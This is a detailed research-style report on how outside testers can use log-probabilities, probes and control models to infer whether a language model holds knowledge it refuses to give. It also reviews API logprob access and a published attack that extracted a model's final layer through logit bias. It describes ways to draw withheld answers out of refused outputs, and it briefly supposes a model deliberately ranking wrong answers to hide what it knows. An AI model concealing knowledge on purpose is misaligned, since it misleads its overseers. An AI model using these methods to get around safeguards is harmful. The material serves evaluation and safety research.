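If these probabilities were 0.30 with both pieces of information, 0.05 with only Shakespeare and 0.01 with only the occupation, the ratios would be 6 and 30, and KaRR would be about 13. The researchers add up the probabilities across different names for the subject and the answer, so computing KaRR requires scoring many prompts. On 410 facts, its rank correlation with human judgements of what models knew was 0.43, compared with 0.17 for checking whether the top prediction was right.

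KaRR would reduce the credit for "French" in the Jean Marais example, because the name makes that word more likely in any sentence. Some credit would remain, because a French name makes "French" especially likely when the question is about language. Asking about people with French names whose native language isn't French would be a better check.

A tester can invent a town, draw its "founder" at random from a list of names and check where the model ranks that name. No model can have learned the answer, so over many such questions the founder's average rank should be in the middle of the list. If the average is closer to the top, the test is somehow giving away the answer.

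A rank among alternatives gives a valid error rate only if someone chose the target at random from the same set, independently of the model. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) makes this point about the closely related problem of proving that a particular text was in a model's training data. The paper recommends planting a randomly chosen piece of false data before training and later comparing its rank with the ranks of the pieces left out.

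Real facts don't meet this condition because their answers aren't drawn at random. Olympia may appear with "Washington" in a model's training data for many reasons besides being the capital, so it could have more than a 1% chance of ranking first among 100 cities even if the model hasn't learned that it is the capital.

The controls so far estimate how often a guess succeeds. The tester also needs to know how often the test detects knowledge the model has. To measure this, they can take harmless questions of the same type and difficulty that the model answers correctly, instruct the model to decline them, and count how often the correct answer still ranks first among the options. If it rarely does, the score is no use for that model. A good result may still overestimate how well the test works on safety refusals, because training could lower the correct answer's rank in a way that an instruction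 doesn't.

### What a control model scores

The most direct way to measure guessing is to give the same test to a model that never learned the facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained models that are close to ideal controls, because they share the same architecture and number of training tokens and differ only in how the data was filtered. For the strongly filtered model, the researchers removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. For the weakly filtered model, they did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase they used a classifier to check the flagged documents and put some back.

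These are the scores, in percent. Choosing at random would give about 25% in every row.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all 1,273 questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| The 405 questions with the clearest clues | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| 1,076 questions with the options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

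The second row covers the 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. With the options hidden, the researchers scored each answer separately by its length-normalised likelihood. The paper's figures for the same model and test differ by less than a point between tables.

The filtered models scored well above chance (25%) on the multiple-choice questions, although the researchers had removed nearly all the relevant documents. On the full set, the unfiltered model scored 27.8 points above chance and the strongly filtered model scored 14.9 points above. A model trained on almost nothing about the filtered topic therefore achieved more than half of the above-chance score that looked like knowledge of it. Removing the 405 questions with clues barely changed this proportion.

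When the options were hidden, the filtered models fell to about chance, while the unfiltered model stayed 11 points above it. This suggests that the filtered models had mostly been comparing options with one another, or using general biology to eliminate some. It also suggests that scoring the words of an answer, where possible, is a better test of stored facts than scoring option letters. But these models weren't refusing to answer, and length normalisation can distort the ranking when a model refuses.

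Filtering might also have lowered the models' scores by removing examples of multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 documents of such questions on other subjects. Both models improved by about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at almost 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format didn't cause the gap.

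An outsider testing a hosted model rarely has a control this good. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes the same difficulty for auditors checking whether a text was in a model's training data. The strongest methods depend on training comparison models, which an auditor facing a single deployed model can't do.

A substitute control model from another developer may guess better or worse than the model under test. Larger models tend to guess better from the answer options alone, so a small control will usually set the guess rate too low and overstate what a larger model knows. A control that has learned some of the facts will set the guess rate too high, which is the safer error for a tester who wants to avoid false claims of knowledge.

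### Two hundred questions, and then one

The choice of guess rate can decide the result. Suppose a model declines 200 four-option questions, and the correct option has the largest share on 70 of them, or 35%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) For *n* questions and a guess rate *p*, the distance from guessing in standard deviations is

*z* = (number correct − *np*) / √( *np*(1 − *p*) )

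With *p* = 0.25, a guesser would get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A score of 70 is 3.3 standard deviations above that average, and a score at least that high would happen by luck roughly once in a thousand tests. Now suppose a control model scores 33% on similar questions. With *p* = 0.33, the average is 66 and the standard deviation is 6.7, so 70 is only 0.6 standard deviations above average. A score at least that high would then happen by luck about three times in ten.

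Even 0.6 standard errors overstates the difference, because the 33% is itself an estimate. If it came from another 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be 4.7 percentage points, and the observed 2-point difference would be only 0.4 standard errors. You would need about 4,500 questions per model for a true difference of 2 points to be two standard errors from zero. Giving both models the same questions can reduce this number, because their shared successes and failures cancel out.

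By the same calculation, the gap between O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered and strongly filtered models on the 868 questions (43.2% and 34.7%) is about 3.7 standard errors. With only 200 questions, the same gap would be about 1.8 standard errors, so a test of that size could easily miss a difference this large.

A single question calls for a different calculation. The tester needs two rates, how often the correct option ranks first when the model knows the fact and how often it does so when the model doesn't. Matched questions can provide an estimate of the former, and a control model or invented facts an estimate of the latter. Bayes' rule then gives

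odds of knowing after the test = odds before × *P*(first | known) / *P*(first | not known)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the correct answer ranks first 90% of the time when the model knows the fact and 25% of the time when it guesses. The ratio of these rates is 3.6, so if the tester began with even odds that the model knew the fact, a first rank raises them to 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78%. If the guess rate is 33% instead, the probability is 73%. If the fact is so obscure that the tester began with a 10% chance that the model knew it, a first rank raises this only to 29%, using the 25% guess rate.

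Asking the question again in other words may add almost nothing, because a clue such as a French name works in every phrasing. If the two phrasings did give independent evidence, ranking the answer first both times would multiply the odds by 13, moving even odds to 93%. Better foils help more because they lower the guess rate. With a guess rate of 1% instead of 25%, a single first rank would move even odds to 99%.

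### Information, knowledge and withholding

A high rank can support three different conclusions, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the model has some information about the answer. Correct answers support this claim if they rank higher than they do for a good control. The information may be partial. A model might have learned that Washington's capital is a small city near the coast, which would put Olympia above Seattle and Spokane without identifying it as the capital.

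Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found a similar limit in tests of whether a model trained on a given example. When such a test correctly identified a training example, it frequently also flagged close neighbours that the model had never seen. They conclude that these tests can identify a group of similar examples that the model memorised, but can't reliably show which of them were in the training data.

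To conclude that the model knows the answer, the tester has to show that the correct answer scores higher than the closest wrong answers in every phrasing, as *K*\* requires, and that a control model can't do the same. Gekhman and colleagues add that rejecting one wrong answer isn't enough, since a model can recognise that "Seattle" is wrong without knowing the right answer.

The strongest possible conclusion is that the model would have given the answer if it hadn't refused. A ranking alone can't establish this. A model may rank Olympia first when asked to judge candidates and still write "Seattle" when it answers freely. In that case the model knows the answer, but the refusal isn't what stops it from saying so.

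On a harmless topic, the tester can check by asking the same questions with and without an instruction to decline. If the model answers correctly without the instruction, it was withholding the answer when it declined. Tao and colleagues did something similar for abstentions when they set "unsure" aside. An outsider has no legitimate way to run this test on a real safety refusal, so the claim that the model knows the answer has to rest on how it handles matched harmless questions or on tests by the developer.

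### Is weak evidence enough if there are many questions?

A rank only slightly better than guessing is weak evidence that the model knows a particular fact, but a tester may be interested in a whole topic. A developer's claim to have filtered a topic out of the training data, for example, covers thousands of facts. If the model consistently does better than a suitable control across that topic, it has learned something there, even if the tester can't tell which facts it knows. O'Brien and colleagues' comparison works this way. The gap of about 8.5 points is persuasive over 868 questions, although the unfiltered model might have guessed the correct answer to any single question.

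The main objection to this is that more questions reduce random error but not bias. If a model knows nothing but guesses right 33% of the time, and the tester wrongly assumes 25%, the model would get about 660 of 2,000 questions right, more than 8 standard deviations above the 500 the tester expects. The tester would report overwhelming evidence of knowledge the model doesn't have, and a larger test would make that evidence look even stronger.

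An average can also hide unreliable individual verdicts. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, object to using average accuracy to judge tests of whether an example was in a model's training data, because it doesn't show whether a test can identify any single example with confidence. They recommend measuring how many true cases a test finds while raising false alarms on at most 0.1% of the others, and most earlier methods did poorly by that standard. Treating a first rank among four options as knowledge gives false alarms on 25% or more of unknown facts, which is far above that limit.

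The evidence a tester needs depends on the claim. Weak evidence over many questions can support the claim that one model has learned more about a topic than another, provided that the control is close and there are enough questions to measure the difference. It isn't enough to show that a model is withholding a particular fact, and it is a risky basis for an accusation. Rezaei and Liu imagine an auditor who uses such a test in court to show that a company trained on data it had no right to use. The company can respond by running the same test on similar data it never used and pointing to the false alarms. A developer accused of leaving hazardous knowledge in its model could respond similarly by showing that a filtered model scores nearly as well.

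## Does a low-ranked answer show that the model never learned it?

A model can store a fact and still give it very little probability, so a low rank doesn't prove that the model never learned the answer. If a developer has filtered a topic out of its training data, correct answers on that topic should rank no higher than guesses. When a tester finds this, the developer may present it as proof that the filtering worked, but the model could still have learned the answers.

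### Knowledge that output probabilities miss

Gekhman and colleagues looked for facts that a model stores but rarely expresses. They say a model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal states ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score computed from its output probabilities. They compared the scores by *K*, the share of right-wrong answer pairs that a score orders correctly.

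For each of about 1,700 questions, a model wrote its most likely answer and 1,000 more, drawn at random according to its own probabilities. A second model marked each answer right or wrong. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer was not among them, so the researchers added it to the candidates. They scored every candidate by its likelihood, its length-normalised likelihood and P(True).

The internal score came from a probe, here a linear classifier. It takes the model's internal state at one layer, after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers trained it on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer.

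The probe had a higher *K* than every output score for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its *K* was 40% higher than the best output score's (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, the gap was 12.5%.

Llama's gap was small because of P(True), the best of the output scores. The two likelihood scores were much further behind the probe. A tester who reads a list of top tokens is using something close to plain likelihood, so they would probably miss more than these percentages suggest.

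On the Volvo B58 question, the model's most likely answer by far was "BMW", but the probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465 and "BMW" at 0.024. The probe put all eight pairs in the right order. No answer reached 0.5, though, so using that threshold to accept or reject individual answers would have rejected the correct ones too.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the true answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. In 7.2% of all questions, the answer also had a likelihood below 0.01. A tester relying on likelihood could easily conclude that the model had never learned these facts. Some of the answers might still have appeared in a list of the 20 most likely tokens, because an answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples.

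The practical gain from the probe was smaller. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%, and adding the true answer to the candidates when it was missing raised it to 32.0%. Most of the potential improvement therefore came from adding correct answers that the models hadn't produced.

Hidden knowledge differs from withheld knowledge, because these models were trying to answer and still failed to produce the fact.

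### Could the probe supply the knowledge itself?

A probe is trained on examples of correct answers, so its success might come from facts in those examples rather than facts stored in the model. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues used different people and things in the training and test questions. They also trained other classifiers on the text alone, without the model's internal states. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these classifiers scored between 49.1% and 50.9%, no better than chance, while the probe scored 64.0%.

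They also trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to recognise easy questions rather than to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

These checks make it unlikely that the probe memorised the answers, but they don't rule out a good guess. Some of a model's wrong answers to "Who is this person married to?" may be invented names, while the true spouse is a real person. If the model's internal state reflects whether a name belongs to someone real, the probe could rank the true spouse first even if the model never learned about the marriage. The text-only classifiers couldn't detect this because they had no access to what the model had learned about each name. A better test would use real people of similar fame as the wrong answers.

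The probe's score of 64.0% is good evidence that internal states contain extra information on average, but the probe is wrong about a third of the time, so it can't show whether a model knows a particular answer.

### Internal signals in models that refuse

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that models normally refuse. They recorded the internal states of three open chat models as the models read a neutral sentence about a subject such as a country or an occupation. They trained linear probes on these states to predict the numerical answers that the models gave when they did not refuse. For some attributes, the correlation between predicted and actual answers exceeded 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Results varied and were generally weaker for the smaller models.

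Probes trained on versions of the models without safety training sometimes worked on the safety-trained versions too, which suggests that training a model to refuse can leave the underlying information largely where it was. However, the researchers compared the probes' predictions with the models' own answers, and many of the questions had no reliable true answer. The result therefore shows that a model can retain an opinion or guess that it refuses to give, but not that it retains a fact.

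*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* does use questions with known answers, to test whether a model's internal state just before it replies predicts that the reply will be correct. Because a question's wording can also indicate how hard it is, the study compares each probe of that state with the best of several classifiers that use only the prompt. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the probe's advantage was 24.9 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B but only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

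Llama declined 62.9% of the PopQA questions, and those counted as incorrect, so the probe might have detected only that Llama was about to refuse. With refusals excluded, the advantage fell only to 20.8 points on PopQA, and from 21.3 to 17.7 on TriviaQA. Most of the signal therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones among the questions Llama attempted. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first figure in each pair relied on text matching and the second on a small model's verdicts. The Llama results also came from a single sample of 800 questions per set.

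A signal that a model is likely to be right doesn't show what the answer is, or that the model has a stored answer to a question it declined. In the same study, changing Qwen3-1.7B's internal state to stop it from abstaining mostly produced errors. At the strongest setting, the model gave wrong answers to 77% of 30 previously declined questions and still declined 17%. On this benchmark, the model abstained only on questions about events after its stated training cutoff, so it most likely didn't know most of the answers.

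### A fact can depend on the prompt

A different prompt may be enough for a model to recall some knowledge that seems hidden. Calderon and Yona suggest that this could explain earlier findings of hidden knowledge. With their colleagues, they tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and treated storing a fact and recalling it as separate abilities.

To test storage, the researchers gave the model the original text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They drew eight replies for each task and counted the fact as encoded if most of the gradable replies to either task were correct. To test recall, they asked four questions without the original text, two in each direction. For example, a model might correctly name the Boardwalk club when asked where the band Oasis played its first gig,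 but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there.

By this measure, the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without written reasoning. Frontier models had encoded nearly as many obscure facts as popular ones, but their recall of obscure facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. A low-ranked answer to a question about an obscure fact is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model never learned the fact.

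Models also had more trouble answering reverse questions than direct ones, but no more trouble recognising the right answer among several options. A tester should reverse the question or offer options before concluding from a low rank that the model lacks the fact, although options also make guessing easier.

In the storage test, a hundred words of context can help a model guess a fact it never learned, just as a French name can. The researchers selected facts they judged hard to guess, but a control model would give a better estimate of how often guessing succeeds. The facts also came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training, so the high storage rates are weak evidence about a topic that a developer has deliberately filtered out.

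Models can recall some facts only after writing out some reasoning. In Calderon and Yona's tests, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reasoning produced correct answers that were otherwise practically unreachable, even for simple questions with no steps to work out. It also found that inventing facts while reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

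An answer that needs this kind of reasoning may be missing from the list at the first position even though the model could recall it. Turning on a reasoning mode may not be enough. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and concluded that they don't do their best recall reasoning by default. When a model declines a question, it may also spend its reasoning on whether to refuse and never try to recall the fact.

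### How training can move an answer up or down

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, showed that training can make correct answers more likely without teaching the facts. They used reinforcement learning to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without reasoning, rewarding only correct answers. They removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions.

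On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. To see where the new correct answers came from, the researchers had drawn 128 answers per question from each model before training. They then looked at the questions that the model had originally got wrong:

| Correct answers among 128 samples before training | Share answered correctly after training |
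|---|---|
| 0 | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that training mostly raised the probability of stored answers that had been unlikely. The first row matters most here because those answers had been too unlikely to appear in 128 attempts. Some of the new correct answers could be lucky guesses, and the models may also have learned what form of answer the questions called for. Training didn't raise accuracy on SimpleQA, a harder set, where it stayed at about 4% to 5%.

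An answer's rank applies only to one version of a model. If the answer ranks first after an update, the earlier version may already have learned the fact.

Refusal training could make the answers' probabilities more alike, leaving the correct answer ahead by so little that a change of wording could reverse the order. Training could also put a wrong answer ahead. Suppose a developer uses correct answers on a sensitive topic as examples of what not to write. The model might learn to give "Olympia" a lower probability than "Seattle" because Olympia is correct.

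No study covered here directly measured these possible effects of refusal training. Gekhman and colleagues offer a related hypothesis about the training that turns a base model into an assistant. This training may concentrate probability on one answer and make correct alternatives that used to be plausible less likely, while the model still classifies them as correct.

A model could also deliberately rank a wrong answer first when it has learned the right one. If it did this every time, its scores could fall below chance. On 200 four-option questions, a score of 20 would be 4.9 standard deviations below the average for guessing, and a model can't avoid the right answers that consistently without some information about them. Misleading questions can also cause low scores, as when a model asked for state capitals picks the largest city in each state, so the tester would need to check that a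 control model doesn't make the same errors. If a model deliberately chose the right answer 25% of the time, its score would be indistinguishable from guessing.

### Does training to forget leave traces?

A model may have learned an answer and still rank it low if its developer later trained it to forget the topic. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training can be detected from a model's outputs. They used two methods, RMU and NPO, to make four open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters forget hazardous topics. RMU pushes the model's internal states on those topics towards a fixed random pattern, while NPO treats text on the topics as examples of what not to write.

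The researchers then trained classifiers to tell each altered model from its original. Classifiers that used only the text of replies to general-knowledge questions detected RMU with an accuracy ranging from 54% for Zephyr-7B, close to chance, to 96% for Yi-34B. NPO was much easier to detect because it also damaged replies on unrelated topics, and even for Zephyr-7B the classifiers were right 99% to 100% of the time. Classifiers that used the network's activations just before the logits were nearly perfect for both methods.

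The training also left traces in the output probabilities. On forgotten topics, it changed how widely the models spread their probability and how much went to the top *k* tokens. A rule combining such measures could tell prompts on forgotten topics from other prompts with over 70% accuracy. A tester with top-*k* logprobs can compute the total probability of the returned tokens, so the change in the top-*k* share is in principle visible from outside.

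NPO tended to concentrate probability on fewer tokens, but an ordinary refusal does the same, so this pattern would be hard to interpret on a declined question. The researchers also trained their classifiers on both the original and altered versions of each model, while an outsider usually has only the altered one. Classifiers trained on one model didn't always work on another. The activation classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B was right only 49% to 58% of the time on the other three models.

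A trace of unlearning would still be useful evidence that a model once learned a topic, since a developer has little reason to make a model forget something it never knew. The trace wouldn't show how much knowledge remains, but such models relearned material quickly in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the remaining knowledge can be substantial. Finding no trace proves little, because RMU was hard to detect in the smallest model.

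### Why high and low ranks are different kinds of evidence

The strength of a high rank depends on how often a guess would do as well. The strength of a low rank depends on how often the test misses a fact that the model knows. Bayes' rule shows the difference. In these invented examples, the tester starts with even odds that the model knows the fact:

| Correct answer ranks first when known | Correct answer ranks first when guessed | Chance that the model knows it, after a first rank | Chance that the model knows it, after a lower rank |
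|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 78% | 12% |
| 90% | 1% | 99% | 9% |
| 40% | 25% | 62% | 44% |
| 40% | 1% | 98% | 38% |

In the last row, the test misses 60% of the facts the model knows. A first rank is still strong evidence that the model knows the fact, because a guess would almost never produce it. A lower rank only reduces the probability that it does from 50% to 38%. Better foils make a high rank stronger evidence of knowledge but barely change how much a low rank counts against it.

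The definitions Calderon and Yona use have the same asymmetry. A fact counts as encoded if the model reliably reproduces it on at least one task, provided that guessing is unlikely. A model that fails on one task may still succeed on another.

For real safety refusals, the rate of missed knowledge is harder to estimate than the guess rate, because the tester needs questions that the model refuses but is already known to be able to answer. Matched harmless questions are an imperfect substitute.

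A low rank is most informative when it persists across a whole topic, in several wordings and formats, and when the same test detects nearly all the known facts on matched harmless questions. Even then, it supports only the claim that the answers are hard to get from this version of the model. To show that the model never learned them, the developer would also need evidence about the training data.

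## What log-probabilities do providers let outside testers see?

Every test described so far depends on what the provider's API returns. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, two of its strongest models in late 2026, return no log-probabilities. Three other GPT-6 models appear to return up to 20 per position, but only if the customer turns reasoning off.

### Access in late November 2026

OpenAI sells access to its models mainly through two interfaces, Chat Completions and the newer Responses. According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for Chat Completions, customers can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI warns that the API sometimes returns fewer, and that newer reasoning models may not accept every parameter.

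For the GPT-6 models, access to logprobs depends on a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies. The lowest value, "none", switches reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove any request for logprobs unless the setting is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that value. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so testers can't get logprobs from them. A customer who moves from GPT-6 Sol to its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, therefore loses access.

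The table gives the position according to the providers' own documentation:

| Models | With reasoning off | With reasoning on | Largest *k* | Prompt scoring | Values taken before temperature and token bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Setting not available | No | None | None documented | Does not apply |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently yes | No | 20 | None documented | Not stated |
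| OpenAI: GPT-5.6, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Not established | Not established | Not established | None documented | Not stated |
| Google (Gemini API and cloud platform), including Gemini 4 Argon | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5.5 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
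| xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, hosts of open-weight models | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

"Not established" means that a limited search found no current statement from the provider. It doesn't mean that the provider withholds logprobs.

"Apparently yes" is an inference. OpenAI rules out logprobs when reasoning is on, which implies that the models accept requests for them when it is off, but OpenAI doesn't say so directly. A tester can check by sending one harmless prompt with reasoning off and counting the alternatives returned.

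It is unclear whether GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6.2 models return logprobs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists "none" among the reasoning settings but doesn't mention logprobs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced models newer than those in the GPT-6 guide. The sample response on the Chat Completions reference page comes from GPT-6.2 Astra and has an empty logprobs field, but the sample request didn't ask for logprobs, so the empty field doesn't show whether the model can return them.

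Some older evidence exists for the other providers. Kainan and Zychlinski received 20 logprobs per position from Gemini 2.0 Flash. But a developer who requested logprobs from the same model got an error message that the model didn't support them, according to *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The developer was using the Gemini API. Google also sells Gemini through its cloud platform, which may have had different rules. Access may also have changed between the two attempts.

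DeepSeek exposed 20 logprobs when Toney-Wails and Wails ran their tests in 2025. Hosts of open-weight models probably differ in what they expose. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, who monitors APIs for unannounced changes, describes interfaces without logprobs as more common than those with them.

### Temperature and the returned values

The last column of the table matters because a provider can alter a model's probabilities before sampling a token. The temperature setting makes sampling more or less random by dividing every logit by the same number, which was 2.5 for Kadavath and colleagues. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together, and lower ones spread them apart.

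In the invented example about the capital of Washington state, the option share for "C" (Olympia) was 0.69. If the API returned values calculated after applying a temperature of 2, the share would be 0.46, and with a temperature of 0.5 it would be 0.93. A tester who compared shares across models or studies could mistake the effect of different settings for a difference in what the models know.

OpenAI doesn't specify on its reference page whether the returned values are from before or after temperature scaling. Setting the temperature to 1 avoids the problem. To find out which values are returned, a tester can also send the same prompt at two temperatures and compare the results. Chauvin notes that logprobs vary slightly between identical requests because the hardware doesn't do its arithmetic in exactly the same way each time, so it is safer to compare averages over several requests.

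A token bias is a number that the customer adds to the logit of a chosen token to make the model more or less likely to write it. In OpenAI's API, the number can range from -100 to 100. Whether the returned logprobs include this bias has mattered more than temperature in the history of access.

### How OpenAI's access has changed

OpenAI's older Completions interface continues plain text instead of replying in a conversation. It returned at most five alternative tokens per position, fewer than OpenAI allows today, but it could also score the tokens in the prompt, a feature Holtzman and colleagues used with GPT-3.

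OpenAI later withdrew prompt scoring. The date is unclear, because OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) begins in October 2023 and has no entry for the change. The company added logprobs to Chat Completions on 15 December 2023, but only for tokens that the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specifications page for that model, now labels Completions a legacy interface and lists it as unsupported.

Until early March 2024, the logprobs that OpenAI returned reflected any token bias the customer had set, and researchers used this to learn about tokens outside the returned list. Developers then found that the API was returning the values from before the bias was applied, although the bias still affected what the model wrote. Testers can therefore no longer use a bias to bring a missing answer into the top 20. OpenAI emailed some customers about the change, but the changelog doesn't mention it, and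 at least one researcher discovered it only when working code failed.

Outside testers lost more access with reasoning models. According to a forum user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has offered no logprobs on such models since o1-preview, which it released in September 2024. GPT-5 didn't offer them either when it came out in August 2025. The same user reports that even gpt-5-chat, which doesn't reason, returned none. The developer who started the thread had used logprobs to judge how reliable answers were, and had to stop requesting them after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

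Customers regained some access to logprobs with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, because they could switch its reasoning off. Its default reasoning setting was "none", and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* lists the same default for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Software developers who integrated these models quote OpenAI's documentation as allowing logprobs only when reasoning is set to "none". The default changed to "medium" from GPT-5.5 onwards, so customers who left the setting alone could no longer get logprobs.

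### What developers found when they tried it

Permission to request logprobs didn't guarantee getting them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several developers tested the models with reasoning off, apparently in March 2026. They varied how many of the likeliest tokens they requested at each position:

| Model | One token requested | Two or more requested |
|---|---|---|
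| GPT-5.1 | Worked | Worked, up to 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Worked | Server error |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Worked | Server error |
| GPT-5.4 | Worked | Server error at first; a later test worked with 20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Not reported | Server error with 20 |

While the errors lasted, a tester could have confirmed that GPT-5.2 was about to refuse but couldn't have seen what ranked below the refusal.

These reports describe how the service behaved on particular days, not OpenAI's policy, and the details suggest a fault more than a decision. When OpenAI deliberately blocks logprobs, its API returns an explicit error message, such as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Here the developers got only a general server error inviting them to try again, and GPT-5.4 later began to work. The developer who started the thread got errors from GPT-5.2 even when requesting only the logprobs of the tokens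 the model wrote, but another developer could not reproduce this.

Testers may also get no logprobs when they force a model to reply in a fixed format. Many APIs let a customer require output that fits a template, which would be a convenient way to make a model start with an option letter. *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that GPT-5.1 returned nine sets of token logprobs for an ordinary greeting but none once a template applied. GPT-5.2 also returned none with a template, while GPT-4.1 returned them normally. An empty list might therefore result from the template rather than from the question or the refusal.

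These failures are easy to detect because the API returns an error or an empty field. Unannounced changes to the numbers would be harder to notice. In the thread on GPT-5, the forum user also claims, without evidence, that OpenAI removes special tokens from the returned values and hides the true probability of any token the model wrote that ranked below the top 20. If this is right, the returned probabilities may differ a little from the model's own, and a tester should be careful when adding them up to estimate the coverage.

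### The attack that led to restrictions

The March 2024 change was a response to a security finding. In *Stealing part of a production language model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that customers could use ordinary API access to copy a commercial model's final layer, the large table of numbers that produces the logits.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" extracted the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. The copies were exact except for certain mathematical transformations that can't be determined from the outputs. The extraction also revealed each model's hidden dimension, the number of values in its internal state at each position, which was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a much more widely used model, the paper recovered the exact hidden dimension and estimated that extracting the full layer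 would cost less than $2,000.

A post accompanying *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how providers responded to the attack. In December 2023, the researchers notified every vulnerable service they knew of, then waited 90 days before publishing. Google changed its interface after that period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March. Both limited requests that combined logprobs with a token bias, which makes the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic wasn't vulnerable because it had never offered a token bias.

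The researchers think the attack probably can't extend beyond the model's final layer, because it relies on a simple mathematical property that only that layer has. One layer isn't enough to run a copy, which weakens the case for restricting access. But the hidden dimension gives competitors a good indication of a model's size, which companies often keep secret. The researchers agreed not to publish the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5-turbo.

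The attack is a good reason to stop customers from combining logprobs with a token bias, and to avoid returning the full list of probabilities, which would reveal the same information more directly. It is a weaker reason to remove a top-20 list that a bias can't influence, and OpenAI kept that list when it responded to the attack in 2024. Something else must therefore explain why reasoning models return no logprobs, and the GPT-6 guide gives no reason.

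OpenAI may limit access to logprobs because a competitor training an imitation of a model can learn more from them than from the text alone, since they show several possible continuations at each position. OpenAI may also see little use for logprobs after a model has reasoned, because the reasoning has usually determined the reply.

Providers might also limit access to log-probabilities because they can reveal answers the model declined to give. Anyone with access, not just a tester, could find a withheld answer among the alternatives to the "I" that opens a refusal. The leak is usually small because only the first token of an unchosen answer is visible, but that is enough to reveal a one-token answer such as an option letter. This motive is speculation, since no provider's statement covered here gives it as a reason.

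### How 20 log-probabilities reveal a model's number format

Even without a token bias, a top-20 list reveals the precision format used for a model's numbers. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Fewer bits save memory and time but allow fewer distinct values. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) showed that 20 logprobs from a single request are enough to tell these formats apart.

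The method relies on the way that softmax produces a log-probability:

ln *p*(*i*) = *z*ᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The second term is the same for every token at that position, so the logprobs are the original logits shifted by one unknown constant. In a coarse format, the logits can take only certain values, so the researchers search for a shift that would put all 20 logprobs back onto allowed values. If a shift works for a coarse format, the model very probably uses that format, because 20 numbers from a finer format would hardly ever all fit by chance.

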